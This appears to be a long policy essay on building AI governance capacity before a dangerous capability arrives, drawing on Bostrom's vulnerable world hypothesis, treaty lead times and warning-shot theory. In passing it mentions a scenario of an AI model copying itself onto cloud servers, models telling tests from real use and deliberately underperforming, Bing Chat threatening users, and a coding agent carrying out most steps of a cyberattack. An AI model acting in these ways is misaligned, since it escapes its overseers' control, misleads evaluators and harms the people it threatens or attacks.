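# Building governance capacity before a dangerous AI capability arrives

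## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the capacities it calls for

Protection against a civilization-threatening technology has to be working before the technology arrives, and building it takes years. Laws have to be drafted, inspectors trained, and rival states brought to agree on what the inspectors may see. The will to fund this work usually comes after an accident or attack has frightened people, when there may be too little time left to complete it. Much of current AI policy is an attempt to work around this problem.

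The usual starting point is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It deals with technology in general and treats AI as only one possible case. Bostrom pictures human invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that humanity cannot put a ball back.

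### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough instead.

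Szilard then faces a dilemma, because his colleagues have little reason to stop publishing unless he explains the danger, and explaining it spreads the secret. Even if he reaches President Roosevelt and the government closes every physics department in the country, some of the students sent home will guess the reason, and physicists abroad will discover the method on their own. A government could instead confiscate the materials, but that would mean seizing glass and batteries everywhere, and Bostrom thinks it could probably muster the support only after nuclear explosions had hit a few cities. In his optimistic scenario, many cities are still destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under harsh surveillance. In his pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

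The story's force depends on how easily it could have been true. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity, so energy is not what keeps bombs out of private hands. Much of the protection comes from nobody knowing an easy way to make the plutonium, which is not the result of any policy. Nielsen also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a wartime chief of staff who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

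### What the hypothesis states

Put loosely, the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more precise version, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has by then "sufficiently" left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. So the hypothesis could be true and civilization could still survive, if it left that condition in time.

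Bostrom defines the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the present world order, by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom he calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

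The anarchy in this definition exists partly within countries, where governments cannot prevent every serious crime by individuals. Even well-run countries have some murders every year. A society can survive that while each murderer can kill only a few people, but it could not if each one could destroy a city.

Bostrom also defines "devastation". It is any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Today 15 per cent of the population is over a billion people, and it is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know whether the default outcome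 is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to some very drastic remedies, and a catastrophe well short of extinction is enough for that purpose.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by the way in which the devastation would come about.

- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. "Easy nukes" is the model case.
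- Type-2a: a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. In the "safe first strike" scenario, each Cold War superpower could have wiped out the other's nuclear forces before they could answer, so that fear alone might have set off a war.
- Type-2b: a great many actors each have a reason to do some slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which temperatures were on course to rise by 15 or 20 degrees and not by about 3.
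- Type-0: the technology carries a hidden risk, and responsible people set off the disaster by accident. A physics experiment that began turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" would be such a case.

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If a year's work by the same five people could produce a pathogen that kills billions, one group's success would be enough to devastate civilization.

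Physicists calculate that the strange-matter accident has a negligible chance of happening, but their analysis may contain a mistake. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one isotope of lithium that they had assumed would not take part in the reaction did.

Bostrom mentions AI in a note to the typology, where he suggests that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could become a real instance of Type-2a. Even if the leading developer wanted no harm, it might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody willing to take bigger risks.

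### Policing, global governance and smaller steps

There are in principle four ways to make a vulnerable world safe, and Bostrom thinks two of them hold little promise as general solutions. One is to stop technological development, which would require almost all invention everywhere to stop and would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour a narrower policy, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, with the aim of having the protection arrive first.

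The other weak option is to change what people want. One might expect that halving the number of would-be destroyers would halve the Type-1 risk. Bostrom puts the reduction at more like 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people a future black ball would require; it might take hundreds, or only one in the whole world. If every order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the residual helps only in the narrow band of cases where the old number would have been enough and the new one is not. (A halving is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range three to six orders wide.)

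That leaves preventive policing and global governance, both in far stronger forms than any that exist. To address Type-1 threats through preventive policing, states would need to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment deters. Bostrom illustrates the extreme with a deliberately Orwellian "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers step in when it flags something. He calculates that monitoring the whole world's population this way would cost about $140 per person per year, in total less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also considers building such a system and keeping it mostly unused until an emergency.

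Domestic surveillance does little about Type-2a vulnerabilities, where the danger lies in what states themselves want to do, and Bostrom concedes that it could make things worse. The remedy there is global governance strong enough to ban all states from using a technology destructively and to enforce the ban. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later essay for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe write that a world government, a sufficiently powerful hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states could fill this role. They do not choose among these. They regard the solution as almost trivial once such an authority exists. That is true, but the whole difficulty is then in establishing the authority, since a state that sees an advantage in striking first has the same reason to refuse inspection.

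Some dangers would call for both remedies. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its own population almost perfectly, and some power above the states would have to deal with any state that refused. Neither remedy would help much against Type-0 vulnerabilities, since by definition even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. Bostrom therefore claims only that the two together would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

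Bostrom writes that in practice it may be prudent to start with partial solutions in the fields where a black ball looks most likely. His examples come mainly from biology. A few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone can buy a synthesis machine. Laboratories could run background checks on staff who handle dangerous work, and suppliers could vet their customers more strictly. Bostrom and van der Merwe would also give the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, more money and the power to verify compliance. Such measures protect against particular scenarios, and possibly only for a time.

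### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a reason to adopt the two general remedies, about as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he does not conclude that the world should adopt them. He also names dangers in the remedies, which he does not try to weigh. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and if the wrong ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival society left to show that another way is better.

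Further evidence will not settle the matter soon because, as Nielsen observes, the hypothesis concerns all possible future technologies and so is not testable in the usual sense. Even if somebody invented a cheap device that wiped everyone out, this would not show that the outcome had been near-inevitable. Nielsen also describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as it is. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly view without arguing for it. Nielsen takes the vulnerable view seriously but still recoils from the panopticon. That combination seems right, and it favours the smaller measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is worth doing even if the hypothesis is probably false, but justifying a worldwide surveillance system would require near certainty that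 it is true.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a lottery, when technologies in fact develop from one another in steps that people can trace. He wants researchers to map the "tech tree" in advance, find the dangerous branches and deal with them there. Bostrom partly meets this objection by allowing that the balls may have textures that give a clue to their colour. How far such foresight reaches matters a great deal for preparation, since nobody can build a specific protection against a danger that nobody can foresee. Ćirković offers some methods and early attempts at mapping single industries, but no full map, and he leaves it to sceptics to prove that one is impossible.

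He also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarian movements, which he believes radicalize many of the people in it. His main example is a character in a novel, and even halving the residual would do only so much to reduce the risk. But his argument is a reason to oppose the panopticon, because oppressive surveillance might produce more of the people it is meant to catch.

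### Governance capacity, warning shots and if-then commitments

Policing and global governance in Bostrom's sense are extreme forms of governance capacity, which is the practical ability to detect a danger, decide what to do and enforce the decision. It includes staff, information and technical tools as well as legal authority. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish a capability, which is one specific thing a government may have to do in a crisis, from capacity, which is how much of that ability it has. They give the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what law would let that agency order the computers shut down, even if it has no view on how likely the event is.

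Their pilot study suggests that the capabilities are needed together. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and call the numbers illustrative.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written for the World Internet Conference by a largely Chinese group, assesses how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of the most advanced AI. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven had them for the resources and means to carry out policy, and six for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could miss secret capabilities and may give too much credit to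 impressive documents. Even so, the countries seem to have made more progress in writing rules than in developing the means to apply them.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a much larger future danger vivid to the public and to decision-makers. Some writers on AI use the term more broadly than others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for events that could persuade people who are waiting for more evidence, often by doing harm. Under this broader usage, an alarming laboratory result could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

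An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, made in advance, that if an AI model has a stated capability, stated protections must be in place, with a delay if they are not. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example that if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. The capability that triggers the commitment is called the capability threshold, or tripwire. People can sign the same commitment even if they disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive. But they need to be able to tell when a model has reached the threshold, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, there is currently no reliable way to confirm this.

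## Why waiting for clear evidence can leave too little time

Bostrom doubts that the world would respond promptly if it waited for a clear threat before strengthening policing and global governance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," he compares this plan to sleeping soundly in the belief that the world will jump out of bed once the alarm rings. A government that takes the hypothesis seriously might still choose to wait, because these measures are expensive and carry their own dangers, and no one can currently identify a black ball (a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it). The government might also expect that, if one came into view, it would know what it was dealing with and have the support of a frightened public.

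### The timing argument

Bostrom's main example is the Cold War. For decades the two superpowers risked nuclear annihilation, either by accident or through an escalating crisis. All sides accepted that the danger was real. Dismantling most of the weapons would have greatly reduced it and saved money, since by his estimate the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. They managed only limited disarmament, and the danger still exists.

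A larger risk of nuclear war might have forced an agreement. President Kennedy thought afterwards that the Cuban missile crisis had carried between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of nuclear war, while the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the chance was always very low. If Kennedy was anywhere near right, it is hard to imagine what size of risk would have been enough. Bostrom adds that a more dangerous technology might also make agreement harder, by giving states stronger reasons to stay out of a treaty or to cheat on it.

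The Cold War is a single case, and Bostrom notes that states dealt successfully with the thinning of the ozone layer. But his argument requires only that agreement be slow. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary and answer objections. States then have to negotiate terms they can all accept, settle the details and set up bodies to carry them out. Domestic opposition can delay agreement for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A single dominant power could impose a solution faster, but a world where one state can dictate to all the others already has a form of global governance.

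The warning may be very short. Bostrom imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing a paper and, a week later, a blogger posting a way for anyone to use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to impose intense controls. A surveillance system good enough for the purpose would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

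Waiting for clear evidence works only if the lead time, L, is no longer than the warning interval, W. The lead time is how long it takes to get a governance capacity from its present state to working reliably. The warning interval is the time between when a danger becomes clear enough to make governments act and when protection must be working.

W can be negative. If protection had to be working in January but governments were not convinced until June, W was minus five months, and no crash programme could have helped. Bostrom gives two ways this could happen. People may be able to keep doubting the danger until the harm has begun. Or those who understand the danger may be unable to explain it in public, like Szilard in the "easy nukes" scenario, and a government in his position would have to ask for extraordinary powers without being able to say why.

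A dangerous AI capability could also exist for some time before any government learns of it, because companies hold the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, points out that leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and keep much of what they know about these internal systems private. Tests may not reveal a danger either, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

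### Where the lead time goes

Past treaties give some idea of how long the diplomatic part takes, and The Option Space, a newsletter that studies past crises for lessons about AI, collects several examples. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for making treaties, took 20 years from the first UN proposal in 1949 to an adopted text in 1969, and it came into force only in 1980. Negotiations on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lasted nine years, from 1973 to 1982. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months, even with a fast-track procedure designed to save time.

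If W were two years, only the Mine Ban Treaty would have arrived in time. The two slow treaties covered very broad subjects, though, and an agreement about one technology could be much simpler. An existing institution also helps. After the Chernobyl accident, states concluded two conventions within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and drafters, and the Soviet Union was already a member. A new forum would first have had to find experts and get both Cold War blocs to trust them.

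A signed treaty also takes time to put into effect. Legislatures have to ratify it and pass laws to implement it, and agencies have to hire and train people and buy equipment. Then they have to find out whether the system works, which for something like Bostrom's panopticon could take longer than installing it.

Some of the lead time for governing AI is needed for research. An inspectorate needs tests that show what a model can do, but according to Bengio and colleagues, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model behaves in real-world use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and in experiments some models have deliberately underperformed. More money would speed up the research, but nobody can schedule a scientific result the way they can schedule hiring.

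These parts can overlap. Researchers can work on tests while diplomats negotiate and agencies recruit, so L depends on the slowest chain of tasks. A government can shorten L by starting that chain early, even if it leaves everything else for later. Test research and legal drafting are slow and fairly cheap. A large inspectorate costs much more but should take less time to set up if the tests and the law already exist.

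### How much warning different dangers give

Type-2b dangers, in which many small harms add up, usually give the most warning. Greenhouse gases take decades to accumulate, governments can penalize polluters after the fact, and it does little harm if a few polluters escape penalties. But Bostrom also describes a version of "worse global warming" in which the gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. In that world, the measurements would look reassuring for most of the time when action was still easy.

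The early nuclear age is the best guide to Type-2a, where powerful states have reasons to do the damage. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from 1945 to 1949. Many of the scientists who had built it wanted international control, but they had little influence by then. The missile submarine eventually steadied the situation, because an attacker could not expect to find and destroy it. Both sides had forces that could survive a first strike by the mid-1960s, so for about 15 years they had neither an agreement nor a secure deterrent, even though everyone could see the danger. The problem with Type-2a may be more that L has no definite end than that W is short, because the states that would have to agree have reasons not to.

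Type-1 dangers, which come from individuals and small groups, depend on how quickly a technology becomes easy to use. Some would begin as specialist techniques. Bostrom thinks that for several years, only trained people in a particular kind of laboratory might be able to use a biological black ball, and that screening those people more closely would give time to develop a more lasting solution. Software will probably allow less time. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which a small number of actors controlled, with AI, which spreads rapidly across states, firms and non-state actors. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them. Screening the developer's staff or customers then doesn't control who uses the copies.

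A Type-0 danger, an accident that nobody foresees, comes without warning because the disaster itself is the first clear evidence. People can sometimes identify such a danger in time by thinking ahead. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American bomb, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. The calculations took some physicists a little time, but without them the first evidence of any such harm would have come from the test itself.

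### Comparing the costs

Suppose a government can build a capacity now or wait until the danger is clear. If the danger never arrives, building early wastes the money. If it arrives with enough warning, a government that waited can still build in time. An early start helps only if the danger arrives and the warning time is shorter than the time needed to build the capacity.

Let p be the chance that the danger arrives, P(W < L) the chance that the warning is then too short, e the chance that the capacity stops the danger, and D the damage. Building early pays if its extra cost is below

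p × P(W < L) × e × D

If p is 5 per cent, P(W < L) is 60 per cent and e is 50 per cent, the product is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015, so spending up to 1.5 per cent of D is worthwhile.

Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is a halving of world GDP for ten years, which would cost five years' output. 1.5 per cent of that loss is 7.5 per cent of one year's output. Bostrom's panopticon would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP a year, so on these numbers the world could run it for more than seven years for less than that amount. That result is a reason to doubt the calculation, which leaves out the loss of privacy and the risk that somebody abuses the system. Those harms could easily outweigh the money saved.

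The inputs are also largely guesses. There are no past cases from which to estimate p, because the technology does not exist yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is "not meaningful" for this reason. The value of e is no more certain. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin doubts that governments can prevent dangerous AI development at all, because compliance is so hard to verify, states will follow their own interests and the technology has too many good uses for restraint to stay popular. He would put the effort into resilience and transparency. P(W < L) is slightly better grounded because past treaties provide some evidence about L, though nobody has measured W.

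The inputs are multiplied together, so errors in them multiply too. If the estimates of p and e are both ten times too high, the sum worth spending falls a hundredfold, to 0.015 per cent of D. By the same measure, that is 0.075 per cent of a year's world output, or somewhat more than $75 billion. This would fund a great deal of test research, legal drafting and training, but not one year of the panopticon. So even if the guesses are very bad, there is still a case for cheap early measures that have some real chance of working, but not for expensive ones.

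The formula also assumes that a half-built capacity prevents no damage. If it would prevent some, the formula overstates the harm of waiting.

It also leaves out learning, which is the main benefit of waiting. The government may learn that the danger isn't real, which saves it the whole cost, or it may learn what kind of capacity to build. Suppose a capacity designed today has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the danger, because its designers have to guess, and one designed in two years would have a 50 per cent chance. Leaving aside any money saved, the delay is worthwhile only if the risk of finishing too late is below 40 per cent, because 60 per cent of 50 is 30. That condition is easy to meet when the danger develops slowly. But *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, warns that advances in AI come within months, whereas earlier technologies took decades to spread.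 At that pace, waiting two years is a large risk. The calculation also assumes that two years of waiting will produce the evidence.

### The case for waiting

The best-known statement of the difficulty is what Collingridge called the dilemma of control, in *The social control of technology* (1980). Society could easily control a technology early in its life but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology has become part of the economy and is very hard to change. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

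Taken by itself, the early stage is a reason to wait. A legislature that regulates a technology it does not understand will probably regulate the wrong thing, and the rule may stay in force after its assumptions prove wrong. For example, some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Such rules made most sense when models improved mainly by getting bigger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements now come increasingly from refining models after the initial training and from letting them use more computing power while they answer, so a model could become much more dangerous without its initial training exceeding the threshold.

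The later stage counts against waiting because L can grow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how people and institutions arrange their affairs around a technology and then have a stake in keeping it. A rule that would have taken a year to pass at the start may take ten once a large industry and its customers oppose it. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes both sides of the dilemma worse because it changes fast, works in ways that outsiders cannot inspect, and spreads through many sectors at once. Chesterman (2023) holds that the real question about an emerging technology is when to regulate it, since some regulation will come anyway.

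Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse instead of trying to predict better. A rule that a government can easily drop in two years does less harm than a permanent one if the guess behind it was wrong, so it needs less evidence.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias that replies to Bostrom, he says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs, bombs or computers. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapons' lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier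 weapons need large support teams.

This is a good reason to lower p for Type-1 dangers, but it has less bearing on Type-2a, since the same index shows how much more damage states can do. A flat record also does not rule out a sudden jump like the one in the "easy nukes" scenario.

Hanson also suspects that policy built around unlikely, extreme scenarios goes wrong, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. This worry is harder to answer. For every such scenario that calls for more governance, somebody can construct one that calls for less, such as a world government that turns tyrannical, and there may be no sound way to weigh them. He still concludes that improving governance capacity should be a priority, but he resists inferring from a frightening story that the state should have more power.

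Attention is also limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI, while making sure they understand the larger danger. An agency with a handful of technical staff can do only so much at once, so when it weighs building capacity early, it should count the work those people would otherwise have done.

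### Getting evidence sooner

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In Collingridge's account, vested interests hold back a regulator who acts late. The evidence dilemma can make a regulator too late even without that resistance, because companies are selling the next generation of models by the time a study of the previous one is finished.

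Some developers have already had to act on incomplete evidence. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous in this way, but the burden of extra safeguards was small compared with the possible harm.

Casper and colleagues object to the demand that regulators wait for evidence. They quote several people who make this demand, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes.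 Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and harms that have never happened have left no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues also compare these calls for evidence with earlier campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries insisted for years that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Companies paid to prolong the kind of denial that can make W negative. The comparison is limited as an argument about AI, though. Tobacco companies were wrong because smoking kills people, and someone who uses similar words about AI may be right. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as part of one camp.

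The paper's more useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and the paper accepts that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Poor understanding is a reason to adopt these rules, because they produce the missing knowledge. Without them, companies have an incentive not to look for problems, since an engineer's email about a possible defect can lose the company a lawsuit. If a registration threshold turns out to be badly chosen, some companies will have filled in unnecessary forms.

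Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. By their count, the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one by February 2025, a government institute for studying AI. One objection to the list is that information leads to more regulation. They answer that information would do so only by persuading people, and that people in a democracy do not need to be protected from information about the technology they use.

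In the timing condition, such rules mainly lengthen W, because governments find out about a danger sooner. They shorten L much less, because an official alerted to a new model by a registration requirement still needs people who can test it and the legal power to stop it.

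## How a warning shot could create political will, and how it could fail to

Many people in AI policy expect a warning shot to start the warning interval. Whether voters then demand protection and a legislature provides it seems to depend a good deal on what was in place before the event. Political scientists have studied these steps since the 1980s, mostly in fields other than AI, but people in AI policy often treat them as obvious.

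### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run more or less independently. The problem stream contains conditions that officials have come to believe they should address. The policy stream contains solutions, which specialists may work on for years before anybody wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens briefly and a large change can pass. A crisis or accident can open a window. Policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who put their time and money into attaching a favoured solution to a problem that officials already care about, can also open one.

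A warning shot acts mainly on the problem stream. Suppose an AI system shuts down a region's bank payments for a week. If specialists have already drafted a workable licensing bill, and the governing party is willing to oppose the industry, the bill may pass within months. If nobody has drafted one, legislators will hold hearings and may have lost interest by the time a bill is ready. If the governing party has promised not to regulate AI, even a good bill may fail.

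*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later research that suggests accidents are less likely to lead to new policy than the model implies. Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a dramatic event does not automatically open a policy window. That depends largely on whether the public was already interested, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organized groups are ready to use the event. Other researchers distinguish a first window, in which an issue gets onto the agenda, from a second, in which a government adopts a policy. In one version, the first window produces only a commitment to act, and a different set of politicians then has to bargain over what that commitment means. A government can therefore respond sincerely to a warning shot without adopting a policy.

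The multiple streams model is more useful as a checklist than for prediction, because after a law has passed, somebody can nearly always say that the streams met. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles that applied the model between 2014 and 2022, and acknowledge the criticism that researchers define its main concepts inconsistently.

Bostrom relies on a simpler mechanism, in which a bad enough event creates political will by itself. In his "easy nukes" scenario, after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would see a surveillance panopticon as urgent. He thinks this reaction is plausible for vulnerabilities that come with several "spectacular warning shots". Where the evidence is less dramatic, the will to act "may never materialize".

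The second half of that claim matters more for AI, because this mechanism can't create political will if the danger gives no such evidence beforehand. The first half is also less comforting than it sounds, because the will appears only after several cities are destroyed, and people then want extreme measures. A frightened public may accept whatever proposal is most readily available.

### Eight criteria

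Some advocates of halting the development of superintelligence have set out eight criteria that a warning shot would have to meet in order to bring about effective action:

- Likely: the event has a realistic chance of happening.
- Timely: it happens while people can still prevent the larger danger.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: the harm comes over a short period, so that people experience a single moment and not a slow change.
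- Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds it has to change, and by enough that they cannot put it down to bad luck.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Met by an available response: a worked-out policy exists, with advocates well placed to push it.

Meeting all eight criteria is hard. If an event had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet all eight only about 17 per cent of the time. The criteria are not really independent, since a disaster that kills thousands is probably both visceral and unexpected. But some of them conflict. An event that everybody thinks likely will not be a surprise, and the most visceral events may require AI so capable that they come too late.

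Surprise is also not much use by itself, Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She left her job and founded the campaign group PauseAI US within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation. It shocked her because she knew why many linguists had thought a machine could not learn language that way, and she had already worked out what it would mean if one did. Someone without that background could be just as startled and conclude nothing. So advocates have the awkward task of teaching people enough to interpret an event without teaching them to expect it.

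The criteria also reflect their proposers' goal of restraint strong enough to prevent superintelligence. A government that wanted only a testing agency and mandatory incident reports could get them after a weaker event, even if the public had not turned against AI in general.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

A pandemic that somebody caused with help from AI is the warning shot people tend to think of first. It is likely enough to take seriously, since AI systems have already made more people capable of dangerous work on pathogens, and developers cannot keep safeguards on models that anyone can download. It would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it is less clear that it would be timely, because a severe pandemic could occupy governments completely while doing little to slow AI developers.

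The main weakness of an AI-assisted pandemic as a warning shot is that it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza came from. Even if investigators established that a person had made the pathogen, they would have to show that AI had helped significantly, and the genome might hold no sign of it. The best evidence would be the culprit's conversations with a model. But a company may keep such records only if its software flagged them as dangerous, and software that failed to block the requests may have failed to flag them too. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could split the work among several accounts or use a model that no company monitors.

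Attribution looks doubtful but not hopeless, because those obstacles apply mainly to an attacker whom nobody catches. If the police arrested someone and seized a computer, they could trace which tools that person had used. A terrorist group might also boast about its methods.

A pandemic might also fail to create a backlash against AI, because researchers would be using AI to look for vaccines and treatments, which would be a strong argument for more of it. Officials would probably focus on preparing for the next outbreak. Someone who wants to stop superintelligence would consider that a failure, but screening DNA orders and monitoring for new outbreaks would be sensible responses to the danger the pandemic had revealed.

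A warning shot might not produce even that response. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings, even though those measures were known and had advocates.

### A cyberattack on infrastructure

An attack on power, water or fuel supplies is clearly a plausible warning shot, because such attacks happened before capable AI existed. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut down the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom. AI agents now do much of this kind of work. In 2025 Anthropic partly disrupted an operation in which its coding agent, Claude Code, had carried out most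 of the steps without human direction. Intruders later used coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies.

The two older attacks also suggest that an event becomes visceral by interrupting ordinary life. The Ukrainian attack was technically more impressive, but few people outside the security community remember it. In the American case, the criminals never touched the pipeline's controls, yet drivers queued for petrol and bought in panic, and the White House stepped in.

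This case is weakest on suddenness and surprise. People have read about cyberattacks for years and seen them in films. If attacks grow a little worse each year, no single one may stand out. To surprise people, an attack would need to do unusual harm, or the AI would need to show an ability that few people thought it had.

An AI incident should be easier to trace to its cause than a pandemic. Investigators can sometimes recognize an AI agent by how fast it writes code, and the company that runs the model may find the activity in its own records. Even so, after a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it remained unconfirmed whether the attackers had used AI.

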